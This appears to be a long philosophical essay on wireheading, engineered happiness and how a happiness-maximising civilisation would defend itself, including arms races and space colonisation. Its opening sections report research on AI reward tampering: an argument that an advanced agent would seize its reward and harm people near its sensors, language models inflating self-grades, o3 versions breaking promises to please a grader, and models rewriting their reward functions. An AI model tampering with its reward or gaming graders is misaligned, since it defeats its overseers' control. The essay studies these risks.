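Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would have reason to take control of its reward. In the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, Cohen explains that such an agent could always use more energy to protect its sensors better. It would devote extraordinary resources to guarding against even a remote chance of a comet strike. Unlike the machine that dismantled its observatories, this agent would keep watching the sky. But it might also kill anyone who could interfere with its sensors, and leave too little energy for people to grow food. These conclusions rest on several assumptions,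 including that the agent tries tampering with its reward.

The position of zero on the reward scale can also matter. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, treated death as the end of all observations and showed that it is equivalent to receiving a reward of 0 for ever. An ideal agent that knows its environment therefore avoids certain death if rewards are positive and seeks death if they are all negative. An engineer would normally expect subtracting 1 from every reward to leave behaviour unchanged, but here it could make an agent suicidal. For a hedonist, zero has a fixed meaning, the absence of both pleasure and pain.

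Martin and his co-authors also found that the longer AIXI survives, the more confident it becomes that it will keep surviving, whatever the true risk, because it has to learn about its environment from experience. Such an agent might do too little to guard against rare disasters.

### How likely is reward tampering?

Tomasik (2014) suggests that whether an agent tampers with its reward depends on whether it judges an action by the goals it has before the action or by those it will have afterwards. If it uses the later goals, it can rewrite them so that everything scores perfectly. If it uses its present goals, it will see that the rewrite would stop it from pursuing them, and refuse. Tomasik therefore expects tampering to be fairly uncommon, because simple agents don't know how to do it and sophisticated ones don't want to. He calls this argument speculative and says he has heard of real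 AIs that did tamper. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) reaches a similar conclusion formally, finding that self-modification is harmless only if the agent foresees its effects and judges them by its current utility function.

Tomasik also asked the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, who replied that only the AIs that do not wirehead would survive. This is less reassuring if Ring and Orseau are right, because an agent that has tampered with its reward may also be very good at surviving. Yampolskiy adds that competition would put little pressure on a singleton, Bostrom's term for a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level.

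Tyler accepts that agents should judge changes by their present goals, but adds that those goals must accurately represent what the designers want. An AI assigned to cool the planet might put its thermometers in liquid nitrogen if its actual goal is a low reading. Rewards make this problem especially difficult because, as Cohen and colleagues argue, an agent can always suppose that sending the reward was itself what pleased its designers, and no observation can prove it wrong. Tyler thinks that reinforcement learning designs are especially vulnerable, and notes that nobody has rigorously proved that real self-modifying systems would keep their goals.

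Yampolskiy's survey reports a consensus that advanced agents would choose not to tamper with their own reward. One argument for this, from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, is that Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he doesn't want people to die. Yampolskiy objects that nobody can perfectly predict what such a pill will do. He argues that an agent that judges changes to itself with 99 per cent accuracy and makes trillions of decisions a second will go wrong almost at once. This overstates the danger, since few of those decisions need to involve changing its goals, and a cautious agent could reject any change it was unsure about. Still, one mistake could remove the goals that would have led the agent to correct it. Yampolskiy concludes that the problem is unsolved.

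### Experiments with language models

Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, had two small language models do a task and then grade their own work. In one condition the grade became the reward, which gave the models direct control of it. In another the reward depended on how good the work actually was.

The difference was largest for summarising news articles. The Llama model that controlled its own reward soon received about 0.95 out of 1, while the actual quality of its summaries was about 0.05. A model whose reward came from outside scored about 0.20 on both. Models also overrated their summaries by about 0.55 when the grade did not affect reward, so tampering does not explain all of the inflation. Mistral, the other model, kept an accuracy of 0.75 in arithmetic while inflating its grades, which suggests that a system can do useful work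 while tampering.

These models tampered when training rewarded tampering and they only had to write a high number. Nothing threatened to take the grade away, so the experiment did not test whether they would have defended it. More capable models also respond to what they believe earns reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. They used invented documents to change what the model believed its grader rewarded. When a late version believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task, it broke a promise in order to finish 87 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. Pursuing a grader's approval is a plausible first step towards seizing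 the reward, though the two are different.

Direct tampering seems to be rare so far. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) discusses a 2024 experiment by Denison and colleagues, in which models that had learned to exploit easier tasks rewrote their own reward functions in less than 1 per cent of trials. Further training did not eliminate the behaviour. According to the review, it is uncertain whether models would do this outside such artificial conditions.

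### Reward and happiness

These agents maximise reward, not happiness. A machine could hold its reward at 1 for a million years without feeling anything, and defending its sensors would then protect no happiness. Yampolskiy knew of no way to make a computer feel pleasure or pain, and saw no reason to think that a program suffers when it loses points.

Even if every unit of reward came with a unit of pleasure, the agent would count only its own reward. Tomasik writes an egoist's utility as the sum of its future rewards, with later rewards counting for less. An agent that starved humanity to protect its sensors could score very high on that measure while greatly reducing aggregate happiness.

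An agent that really aimed at everyone's happiness would have no use for a delusion box, because a false report that people are happy doesn't make them happy. It might still wirehead the people themselves, but it would then have a reason to keep them safe.

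## Protection without a separate class: staying happy and alert

Happy people who can still notice danger, and want to avoid it, may not need anyone else to protect them. Uniform bliss would give people no signal that something is wrong. Pearce would keep that signal without the suffering by letting people's feelings vary only between good and sublime. If this works, a hedonist needs no separate body of guardians.

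Pearce calls this design "gradients of well-being". Mental life is always pleasant, but how pleasant it is varies, and the variation still carries information. He argues in *The Hedonistic Imperative* that survival depends on sensitivity to changes in one's body and surroundings, "not our absolute location on the pleasure-pain axis". A man who is delighted all day but slightly less delighted at a cliff edge gets a warning, just as a man who is miserable all day does when he feels slightly worse there.

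### How gradients would replace pain

Most people have a typical mood, called the hedonic set-point, that they return to after good or bad news. Pearce observes that lottery winners and newlyweds tend to drift back to theirs, so he wants to raise the set-point, at first with drugs and later by changing inherited genes. The rest of the range of feelings has to rise too, until even the worst feeling a person can have is pleasant.

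Under Pearce's proposal, moods would still vary with events, whereas a wirehead is happy about nothing in particular. The descendants Pearce imagines would be overjoyed about a piece of music and somewhat less happy about a leaking roof, so they would have a reason to fix it.

A fall from great to moderate pleasure would then signal injury, as pain does now. Nerves that detect injury currently connect to cells that produce pain. Pearce suggests connecting them instead to cells that produce slightly less pleasure than their neighbours. A child who touched a stove would feel her pleasure fade and learn to avoid stoves. Alternatively, implants modelled on robot sensors could detect injury without producing any feeling.

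He applies the same idea to other people's injuries. If an accident mangles a friend's body, she stays happy, though less happy than before. You stay happy too, but you work to restore her to her best, with more willpower than anyone has today.

Pearce accepts that crude pleasure-seeking could destroy people's ability to survive on their own. He blames certain types of pleasure for this, whatever their intensity. *Wirehead Hedonism versus paradise engineering* offers some support, reporting that rats and monkeys with unlimited heroin still find time to eat and sleep, unlike those with unlimited cocaine. However, cocaine works by raising dopamine, the chemical Pearce wants to boost to keep people motivated. Stronger motivation helps people survive only if enough of it goes into looking after themselves.

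### The same choices on a higher scale

Suppose moods now run from −10 to +10, where 0 is neither pleasant nor unpleasant. Engineers compress this range to a quarter of its width and raise it, so it runs from +5 to +10. An old mood *m* becomes 7.5 + *m*/4.

| Situation | Old mood | New mood |
|---|---|---|
| Losing the house in a fire | −10 | 5 |
| Holding on to a hot pan | −8 | 5.5 |
| Dropping the pan and losing dinner | 0 | 7.5 |
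| Spending the evening repairing a heater | 3 | 8.25 |
| Spending the evening at rest | 4 | 8.5 |

A woman who always chooses the better mood will drop the pan on either mood scale. She will also make the same choices about risk. Suppose the faulty heater has a one in ten chance of burning the house down if she rests instead of repairing it. On the old scale, resting has an expected mood of 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × (−10) = 2.6, which is worse than the 3 she gets from repairing it. On the new scale, resting gives 0.9 × 8.5 + 0.1 × 5 = 8.15, which is worse than 8.25. She repairs the heater in both cases, because multiplying every mood by the same positive number and adding a constant never changes which option has the highest expected mood.

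This works only for outcomes on the scale. Death is not on the scale and stays at 0, as in Martin, Everitt and Hutter's model, so anyone on the new scale who cared only about mood would prefer to live. This fits Pearce's claim that very happy people have a fierce will to survive.

### Does a smaller drop work in an emergency?

The woman with the pan never makes a mistake, but real people do, especially when the difference between two options is small. Letting go of the pan used to improve her mood by 8 points, but now improves it by only 2.

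In a common model of imperfect choice, the chance of picking the better of two options is 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᵈ), where *d* is the difference in value between them. She lets go 99.97 per cent of the time when the difference is 8, but only 88 per cent of the time when it is 2. If the engineers had compressed all her moods into the range from 9 to 10, the difference would be 0.4 and she would let go about 60 per cent of the time, not much better than chance.

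These figures assume that the randomness in her choices stays the same while her moods move closer together. If the engineers made her four times as sensitive to differences in mood, a gap of 2 would work as well as a gap of 8 did before. So the proposal requires a brain that is both happier and able to detect and act on smaller differences in mood, and nobody has shown that such a brain is possible.

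Pearce replies to a related worry, that people whose moods varied only very slightly would be unable to choose, like the donkey in the fable that starves between two equally attractive stacks of hay. He answers that happy people are decisive and depressed people put off decisions. This addresses hesitation but not error, since a decisive person can quickly make the wrong choice. His own description of euphoric mania, in which everything feels "utterly right", includes reckless spending and delusions. Pearce hopes to combine the energy of such states with calm and emotional stability, which would help if engineers could do it.

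Agony also interrupts whatever a person is doing, which a comparison of moods leaves out. The patients who ignored Paul Brand's painless alarm show why this matters, although the alarm was only a noise and their wish to finish the job was as strong as ever. In Pearce's world the pleasure of finishing would shrink along with everything else, so a smaller warning might be enough.

Agony is not always a good guide to action. Pearce cites learned helplessness, in which an animal that has found no way to escape something painful becomes lethargic and may not try to escape even when a way out appears. A person whose worst moments were still pleasant might keep looking for a way out.

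Because wanting and liking are separable, engineers might also restore urgency by attaching an overwhelming urge to a very small fall in pleasure. The woman would then drop the pan at once and barely feel worse. But if the urge alone is enough to make her drop it, it is unclear why she needs to feel any worse.

Pearce allows that some critical acts of judgement may turn out to require unpleasant feelings. If they do, he says, people who value such judgement more than the end of suffering would have a reason to reject his project.

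### Would happy people be easy to rule?

In Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, a ruling caste keeps the population docile with a pleasure drug called soma. To the charge that his own paradise would leave people equally at the mercy of their rulers, Pearce replies that happiness makes people harder to dominate. On the account he favours, depression evolved partly as a way of submitting to stronger rivals without getting hurt. It is most common among the poor, while mania is most common in the upper classes. Animals given drugs that raise serotonin, another chemical messenger, rise in the social hierarchy or stop accepting a subordinate place in it.

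Pearce made the same case in "Brave New World?", a 2000 essay that he reprinted in *Can Biotechnology Abolish Suffering?* (2017). He conceded there that the argument is not decisive, because properly controlled human studies are lacking. In *The Hedonistic Imperative* he also called his stories about single brain chemicals a travesty of the truth.

The evidence has other weaknesses. Poverty may cause depression, in which case curing the depression would not necessarily change who holds power. The animal results also concern rank, which is relative. A drug can help one monkey rise above its untreated rivals, but it can't raise the rank of every monkey in a troop. They might all become less submissive, which is closer to what Pearce needs.

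He also thinks a population that depended on a drug would be hard to govern, because nobody is more rebellious than an addict without a fix. Rulers could threaten to withhold the drug, but carrying out the threat would cause a revolt. The threat alone may be enough to control people, though. Inherited happiness is safer in this respect because nobody can cut off the supply. But Pearce expects people to stop ageing and society to regulate births, so whoever decided which children to create could also decide how obedient they would be.

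### Would they be easy to conquer?

Unselfish, contented people might be easy to exploit. In *Wirehead Hedonism versus paradise engineering*, Pearce accepts that naturally happy and unanxious creatures on the African savannah tended to leave fewer offspring or get eaten, so he has to explain why they would do better in future.

He answers that being happy is different from being unselfish. Wireheads would die out unless they had first stopped ageing, because they don't want to raise children. People with gradients of well-being would still want to have children and protect them, so he sees no reason why happiness alone should put them at a disadvantage.

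Unselfishness is harder to defend. Under natural selection, kind people often lose to those who cheat them. Pearce argues that this could change once parents choose their children's genes. If they prefer loving children to aggressive ones, genes for kindness will spread because they make children kind, and a few selfish mutants will not take over. He calls this "scenario-spinning, not true game-theoretic modelling".

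He also considers the case where people remain selfish and happiness does make them vulnerable. They would then have a selfish reason to make everyone else happy and well disposed too, and to ensure that any new beings they created were benevolent. This would be a kind of collective defence, because it would remove other people's motives to attack.

It could work within a society that has access to all its members and a say in who is born. It would not stop an enemy who refused treatment, and Pearce admits that some people may go on having children in the old way for a long time. It also would not stop a hostile civilisation from another planet, though he thinks there is probably none nearby, since astronomers have found no sign of one.

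Even well-armed people might not fight, because raising their mood changes what they stand to lose. Suppose an invader offers a village peace on harsh terms. Surrender would mean living at a mood of 2 on the old scale. Resistance would give each villager an 80 per cent chance of living at 8 and a 20 per cent chance of dying. The expected values are 2 for surrender and 0.8 × 8 = 6.4 for resistance, so the villagers fight. On the new scale, surrender is worth 8 and resistance 0.8 × 9.5 = 7.6, so they give in.

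This assumes that lives are equally long under either regime, that the villagers consider only their own happiness, and that the invader does not alter their brains. If the villagers cared about their descendants or expected the invader to take away their happiness, they might still fight. But the example suggests that the will to survive that Pearce attributes to happy people could make them easier to conquer.

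### Unhappiness as a source of catastrophe

Pearce also argues that unhappy people are the greater danger. In *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss*, an excerpt from a 2013 essay, he imagines that instructions for an infectious and invariably lethal germ have become public. The germ takes effect only after a delay, so it can spread unnoticed. He thinks only permanent totalitarian surveillance could hope to stop a misanthrope or an idealist from using it, and even this would probably fail. But he argues that people who were happy by nature would be "incapable of envisaging" such a weapon. He therefore regards suffering in intelligent beings as a deep source of existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster.

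The argument is plausible for attacks that come from despair or hatred. A society that removed those motives might need fewer guards, which would matter to a hedonist. The argument is less convincing for Pearce's idealist, who might be cheerful and still sincerely believe that the world would be better without people. It also doesn't cover accidents, such as a contented scientist spilling a sample.

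People who can't imagine the weapon can't develop a vaccine in advance or notice that someone is preparing an attack. This would matter little if nobody on Earth could imagine it, but one person who could would face a population with no defences. Pearce says elsewhere that people should keep access to even the most dreadful memories as long as the horrors of the past might return. The descendants he envisages would need to understand malice without feeling it.

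### Wireheading without getting stuck

Pearce is mainly concerned with differences in how good people feel. In *Wireheading Done Right*, Gómez Emilsson (2016) adds differences in the kind of pleasure, distinguishing fast, slow and spiritual euphoria. Fast euphoria comes from stimulants, exercise or looking forward to something, and slow euphoria comes from opioids, massage or a hug. Spiritual euphoria comes from philosophy, meditation or psychedelic drugs and changes how people see the world as a whole.

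Fast, slow and spiritual euphoria are each risky on their own. Fast euphoria makes people energetic but narrows their attention to the present. In Gómez Emilsson's example, a woman can normally identify with herself in 2059 and save for retirement. During the three to nine hours that methamphetamine lasts, she can identify only with her present self. Such a person might respond quickly to an intruder but would be unlikely to pay for a telescope to look for asteroids. Slow euphoria may help people think decades ahead, but too much of it leaves them unproductive. Spiritual euphoria can bring bizarre beliefs.

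His solution draws on his earlier research into how emotions follow one another. He had analysed the moods of hundreds of thousands of social network users, who chose their current mood from 176 words. People tended to move within groups of related emotions, but a few emotions, such as feeling hopeful or relieved, led from the depressive group to the positive one. Gómez Emilsson proposes to rewire these transitions so that each kind of euphoria gradually weakens and makes the next one easier to reach. Fast euphoria would lead to spiritual, spiritual to slow, and slow back to fast.

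Link and Leona, two fictional friends, live this way. They work energetically in the morning and explore strange and wonderful states of mind in the afternoon. At night they relax as deeply as if they had taken heroin, without the harm. They are never unhappy, but they never want to stay in the same state for long, so they don't get stuck like the rat at the lever.

The cycle takes 24 hours whatever happens outside, so it wouldn't alert Leona to a fire in her house. To address this, Gómez Emilsson also requires wireheads to have a good enough mental model of their physical and social surroundings, resist mind control, and be able to leave any state they are in. Leaving might be difficult at night. A community could stagger its members' cycles so that some were always in the energetic phase, and its happy members would then take turns as guardians.

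Gómez Emilsson worries less about fires than about competition. He defines a pure replicator as an intelligence that doesn't care how it or anyone else feels and puts everything into surviving and multiplying. It has an advantage because it devotes no resources to making life pleasant. He borrows an example from the economist Robin Hanson, who imagined an economy of digital minds that copy themselves and work almost all the time. If smiling wasted energy and did nothing for output, competition would eliminate it. Gómez Emilsson suspects that the replicators hardest to stop would be ordinary people who slowly gave up everything except work.

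Unless something limited the competition, happy people would need to be almost exactly as competitive as beings that sacrifice happiness, because even a small advantage compounds. For illustration, if two populations start at the same size and one grows 1 per cent faster in every generation, the faster-growing one will be about 21,000 times as large after 1,000 generations.

Gómez Emilsson proposes that wireheads earn their living by discovering new and better states of mind and selling instructions for reaching them. He argues that a strategy lasts only if it does well against other strong strategies, does well against itself, and can resist rivals designed to beat it. Wireheads who shared their discoveries would meet the second condition. To meet the third, he relies on their knowledge of consciousness to keep others from outsmarting them, and would admit only benevolent researchers. This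 seems optimistic, because experts on consciousness may know nothing about military defence.

He recognises that the first condition is the main difficulty. The wireheads can prosper only while other people want what they sell, and pure replicators have no use for better feelings. The plan might keep replicators from gaining power, but it would fail once they controlled most of the economy. He therefore wants to start soon, while people still spend money on music, films and sex.

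### The pleasure given up at the top

Even if alert happiness is safe, it is not the greatest possible happiness at any given moment. Suppose people on the scale from 5 to 10 have an average mood of 8. They give up a fifth of the happiness they would have at a constant 10. Narrowing the range to between 9 and 10 would reduce the loss to a tenth at most, but it would also make the warnings harder to notice. The group averaging 8 would produce more total happiness than the same number of people in undefended bliss if it lasted more than a quarter longer.

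A strict maximiser could also keep everyone at 10 and let machines keep watch. Pearce acknowledges this option. He notes that software already processes information without feeling anything, so dips in pleasure may eventually become unnecessary, and a rational superintelligence might not tolerate them. He thinks classical utilitarianism demands a universe of hedonium. Gradients are a compromise by that standard, and he calls them a "practical stopgap".

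He prefers them mostly for practical reasons. They are easier to build than a civilisation that leaves everything to machines, and more people would accept them. They also let people survive while competition remains, whereas uniformly happy beings would lose out to those who have more children. Most of these reasons could disappear if machines became reliable and no competitors remained. Pearce thinks all but the most ardent utilitarians would accept the loss of pleasure, but those utilitarians are the ones who take the goal of maximising happiness literally.

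In *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss* he suggests giving them nearly everything they want. Intelligent beings with gradients of well-being would keep one or more small regions of the universe, and hedonium would fill the rest. He expects few people to object, just as few would mind if someone turned a rock on the far side of the moon into hedonium. He also argues that such beings, unlike those in uniform bliss, could act as responsible stewards of the universe. If the surrounding hedonium needed protection, they or their machines would have to provide it, so the happy and alert would become a separate class of guardians after all.

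## Defence as an investment in later happiness

Hedonium cannot protect itself, so somebody would have to use resources to protect it. A maximiser of total happiness has its own reason to do so, because defence makes pleasure in later years more likely, even though it produces none this year. Similarly, a farmer eats less of the harvest to have seed for the spring. The maximiser still has to decide how much of its resources to use for defence.

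### How much defence is worth buying

A simple model gives an answer. Its figures are illustrations, not estimates of any real danger.

Suppose a civilisation has resources *R* every year, and each unit it spends on bliss yields *b* units of happiness. It spends a share *d* of its resources on defence and the rest on bliss. Its yearly chance of destruction is

*h*(*d*) = *h*₀*e*⁻ᵏᵈ

where *h*₀ is the chance with no defence, *e* is about 2.718, and *k* measures how effective defence is. If *k* is 5, moving another 1 per cent of all resources into defence removes about 5 per cent of the remaining risk. A civilisation with a constant yearly risk *h* lasts 1/*h* years on average, so its expected total happiness is *bR*(1 − *d*)/*h*(*d*).

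Each extra percentage point of defence lengthens the civilisation's expected life by about *k* per cent, but it also removes a growing share of the remaining bliss. The first point removes 1 per cent, but once defence uses 80 per cent of resources, another point removes 5 per cent. The civilisation should expand its defences until the gain and the loss are equal, which happens when 1/(1 − *d*) = *k*. The best share of resources for defence is therefore 1 − 1/*k* if *k* is above 1, and zero otherwise.

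With *h*₀ at 1 per cent and *k* at 5, a civilisation that cared only about pleasure would do best to spend 80 per cent of its resources on defence. Without defence, it would last 100 years on average and produce an expected total of 100*bR*. With defence, its yearly risk would fall to about 0.018 per cent and it would last about 5,460 years on average. It would produce only a fifth as much happiness each year, but its expected total would be 1,092*bR*, about 10.9 times the undefended total.

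The best share does not depend on *b*, so inventing a more intense bliss would not change it. There would be more to lose, but each unit of defence would also mean giving up more pleasure. More surprisingly, the share does not depend on *h*₀ either, so a civilisation in hardly any danger should devote the same share to defence as one in great danger. This is because the model assumes that happiness could continue for ever if nothing destroyed it.

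That assumption is unrealistic, since no amount of spending removes every risk. One conceivable example is vacuum decay, a collapse of space into a lower-energy state that would spread at nearly the speed of light and pass through any fortification. If we add an unavoidable risk of 0.1 per cent a year, the best share for *k* = 5 falls to about 52 per cent, and the expected total is about three times what it would be without defence.

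| Effectiveness of defence (*k*) | Best share, all risk removable | Total compared with no defence | Best share, 0.1% risk unavoidable | Total compared with no defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 1 | 0% | 1 |
| 2 | 50% | 1.4 | 39% | 1.2 |
| 5 | 80% | 10.9 | 52% | 3.0 |
| 10 | 90% | 810 | 39% | 5.6 |
| 100 | 99% | about 10⁴¹ | 7% | 10.1 |

If all risk is avoidable, more effective defences justify devoting more resources to defence, until the model predicts a civilisation lasting many times longer than the stars. If some risk is unavoidable, the best share of resources to devote to defence first rises and then falls as defences improve. Very effective defences soon make the avoidable risk much smaller than the unavoidable risk, and any further resources put into defence are wasted. A hedonist should therefore hope for effective defences that need few resources, leaving most for bliss.

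Counting each year's happiness as worth 0.1 per cent less than the previous year's has almost the same effect as an unavoidable risk of 0.1 per cent a year. Classical utilitarians usually reject such discounting, so they have reason to spend more on defence than people who care less about the distant future.

The model also assumes that defence produces no happiness, but if guardians enjoyed their work, defence would sacrifice less happiness. It assumes that destruction is all or nothing, but a civilisation spread over many stars might lose only a few of them.

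### Arms races

Unlike an asteroid, an enemy may respond to a weapon by building another. In a second illustration, two equal civilisations threaten each other, and the risk to each depends on the difference between their spending on defence. If they spend shares *d*₁ and *d*₂, the yearly risk to the first is *h*₀*e*^(−*k*(*d*₁ − *d*₂)). Let *h*₀ be 1 per cent and *k* be 5 again, and let one unit be a civilisation's happiness in a year when it spends everything on bliss. The table gives the expected total happiness for one civilisation.

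| Its own spending | Rival spends nothing | Rival spends 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 1.8 |
| 80% | 1,092 | 20 |

Whatever the rival does, spending 80 per cent is better than spending nothing. But if both do so, their efforts cancel out. Each faces the same 1 per cent risk as before and has only a fifth of the happiness it would have if both disarmed. More effective weapons make this worse. With *k* at 20, each would put 95 per cent of its resources into the race and expect only 5 units.

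The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) uses arms races in his talk *Can goodness compete?* as an example of "negative sum dynamics", in which competition leaves everyone worse off than some available alternative. The remedy is for the parties to foresee the waste and make credible commitments to avoid it. Carlsmith is optimistic that they often can, since nobody wants the waste. The commitments must be credible because, as the table shows, disarming together raises each side from 20 units to 100, but a side that secretly rearms can expect 1,092. A singleton would have no rival to race against, though it would bring other dangers.

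The example assumes that a unit of weapons fully cancels a unit of the other side's defence. If it cancels only half a unit, two civilisations that each spend 80 per cent face a risk of about 0.14 per cent and expect about 148 units, more than if neither had spent anything. In this model, both sides are better off with the arms race than with no defences as long as a unit of weapons cancels less than about 60 per cent of a unit of defence. A hedonist's prospects among rivals therefore depend heavily on whether attack or defence has the advantage.

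### Always investing, never enjoying

Even without a rival, a maximiser could invest for so long that it never enjoyed anything. Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) quotes a puzzle that the philosopher John Pollock published in 1983, about when to drink a bottle of EverBetter Wine, which improves for ever. Whatever day its owner chooses, the next day would be better. But if she always waits, she never drinks the wine, which is worse than drinking it on any day.

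*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes a similar trap for artificial agents. An agent has a reservoir that becomes more valuable the longer the agent leaves it untapped. If the agent believes it has unlimited time, it never taps the reservoir and keeps spending resources to maintain it. A hedonist civilisation could do the same by maintaining its guards forever and never starting the happiness they are meant to protect.

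Pollock came to think that looking for the best plan is a mistake. In *Against Optimality*, he imagines an office robot that must deliver a document to one of two offices. Delivering it to the first office is slightly better. But delivering it to the second and then recharging the battery is better still, and delivering it to the first and then recharging is better than that. For almost any plan, there is a longer one that is better. Pollock (2005), in *Plans And Decisions*, concluded that decision-making has no precise target and never finishes, so a rational agent adopts plans and keeps improving them. On this view, the owner of the wine does not need to find a perfect date before she opens the bottle. This is reasonable advice for people, but it doesn't give a strict maximiser a date either.

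Danger can give a civilisation a reason to stop waiting and spend its resources on happiness. Suppose its resources grow by 3 per cent a year, and it has a 1 per cent chance each year of losing everything. Waiting a year multiplies its expected resources by 1.03 × 0.99, or about 1.02, so it should wait. Once growth falls to about 1 per cent, waiting no longer increases its expected resources.

Growth slows down for a civilisation that spreads through space at a constant speed. The volume it controls rises with the cube of the time *t* since it set out, so its yearly growth rate is about 3/*t*. If it faces a constant risk of one in a million a year, it should stop investing after about 3 million years, even in an infinite universe. But spreading out may also make it safer. If the yearly risk also falls in proportion to 1/*t* and stays below 3/*t*, the growth rate always exceeds the risk, and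 the maximiser never stops investing unless growth itself reaches a limit.

### Eudaimonians and Locusts

Such a limit is central to an argument that Carl Shulman published in 2012 on his blog, Reflective Disequilibrium. He imagined two advanced civilisations that start colonising an otherwise empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people who lead rich, happy lives. The Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible, and they produce little welfare or even misery. If the Locusts were bound to capture nearly everything, nobody could do much to secure a happy universe. An even split would be half as good as the Eudaimonians having the whole universe.

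Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians would be almost exactly as competitive as Locusts, because they can first expand as Locusts do, at close to the maximum speed, and turn their resources into welfare only after they have reached the most distant accessible galaxies.

To do this, they have to carry their goal with them. Shulman expected colonisation to rely on probes that would fly to a star, build copies of themselves there and send those on. Each would need an AI, star maps and technical knowledge, perhaps many exabytes of data (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). An instruction to produce welfare eventually might add a billionth to that, and it could even be a simple order to obey later messages. Since data storage would be a small part of a probe's mass, Shulman thought the extra instruction might slow travel by only a trillionth. Over 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would fall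 a hundredth of a light year behind the Locusts, less than four days' travel at the speed of light. Collisions with dust and the uneven spacing of stars would matter much more.

This is a strong reply to Gómez Emilsson's worry that even a small advantage compounds. After 1,000 generations, a population that grows a trillionth faster per generation is only a billionth larger.

A handicap of a trillionth would still decide the race if it lasted long enough. Shulman calculated that if resources extended without limit, the Locusts would eventually surround the Eudaimonians and take almost everything outside the sphere the Eudaimonians already held. But space is expanding, and distant galaxies recede faster than near ones, so probes can reach only those within a few billion light years. The race therefore ends before the handicap matters.

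Shulman also explains when the Eudaimonians should switch from capturing resources to enjoying them, which nobody had done under "Welcome to Heaven". They should switch gradually, as the unclaimed territory runs out. Robin Hanson had warned that colonisers might burn the "cosmic commons", wasting vast resources to go slightly faster. For instance, they might dismantle whole solar systems to build rockets with a one in 10 trillion chance of reaching the frontier. Shulman accepted that the Eudaimonians would do some of this at first, when a small gain in speed could win many future colonies. As the universe filled up, each gain would win fewer colonies, and they would have no reason to burn the last resources.

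Trammell (2019), in *The potatium shockwave*, considered how thoroughly robots should optimise each planet they reach. If each improvement in an experience takes more effort than the last, robots with endless room to expand would create mediocre pleasures on many planets and move on, instead of perfecting each one. When time is finite and expansion brings diminishing returns, improving the planets they already have becomes worthwhile. So even a pure hedonist might wait until the later stages of colonisation to create anything close to hedonium.

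### Would the plan survive the journey?

In the comments, Hanson agreed with Shulman's main point, provided that the Eudaimonians competed as hard as everyone else at first and began with a large enough share of the frontier. But he thought this would require a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience.

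The probes would also have to keep the same goal through a huge number of copies. One commenter worried that mutations might produce probes that no longer cared about happiness and therefore spread faster. Shulman expected such value drift (a gradual change in goals between copies) to be rare, because computers can compare several copies of their instructions and correct errors. This works well against random damage, but it would not help if a probe decided, after proper deliberation, that a different goal was better.

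The same commenter doubted that anyone would pay to spread happiness billions of years in the future. Shulman answered that the first launches would need a huge mobilisation, and that people would struggle to get excited about launching Locusts. Probes with a purpose could give their builders defence and scientific information, and some nearby ones could send resources home.

A hedonist would count happiness and suffering during colonisation as well as afterwards. If probes could feel, and each one that ran out of energy experienced something like starving to death, the misery of colonisation might outweigh the later happiness. Shulman thought this unlikely, because a probe consists mostly of fuel, engines and shielding and has little capacity for computation, while the settled systems would have far more. The commenter eventually agreed that he had probably been somewhat too pessimistic.

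His hardest question was what happens after the race if attackers can easily take settled systems, because their owners would then have to spend everything on defence or lose them. Shulman pointed to the great distances between stars, but conceded that the need for defence might interfere with some long-term plans. For example, a civilisation might prefer to use its energy slowly over trillions of years, because colder computers can do more computation with it. If holding out that long was too difficult, it could use the energy quickly and get less computation. A civilisation that wants to maximise happiness could therefore consume its resources before an enemy arrives, instead of having to win a war.

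Carlsmith is less confident that good values can compete. Shulman's argument assumes that agents with good values can copy whatever their rivals do, which Carlsmith calls the strategy-stealing assumption. A utilitarian and an agent that wants only paperclips could behave identically until the end, when one makes hedonium and the other makes paperclips. They could also agree not to waste resources fighting each other. Locusts have no motive to make such an agreement, because they enjoy nothing that a war would take from them. In the arms race above, a rival that spent all its resources on weapons would leave the hedonist with about 7 units at best, compared with 100 if neither side had armed. Carlsmith adds that the most competitive strategy might involve suffering, which would count against it for a hedonist but not for a Locust.

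He therefore thinks the best futures would probably require limits on some kinds of competition, including a ban on creating agents with Locust-like values. He finds this frightening too, because anyone with enough power to enforce such limits could misuse it. The ban would also have to come early, as it would not stop Locusts that had already grown powerful elsewhere.

### Attack and defence in space

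Carlsmith said that people often tell him they are confident defence has the advantage in space, and that their confidence surprises him. A few months later, the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued for that view in detail in *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* (2025). He considered a war between two civilisations of similar strength in galaxies 2.5 million light years apart, each able to use the energy of all the stars in its galaxy. He concluded that an attacker would have to use far more resources than a prepared defender, and would probably lose more in the war than it could gain from the conquered galaxy.

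Rob Wiblin, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, explained the argument in a 2026 video. An attacker could use lasers, very fast missiles or invasion ships. Lasers arrive without warning, and one with the power Wiblin gives could break up the Earth in about a thousandth of a second. But the attacker sees its target as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. The beam can therefore hit a star or a planet, whose path is predictable, but not a habitat that keeps changing course.

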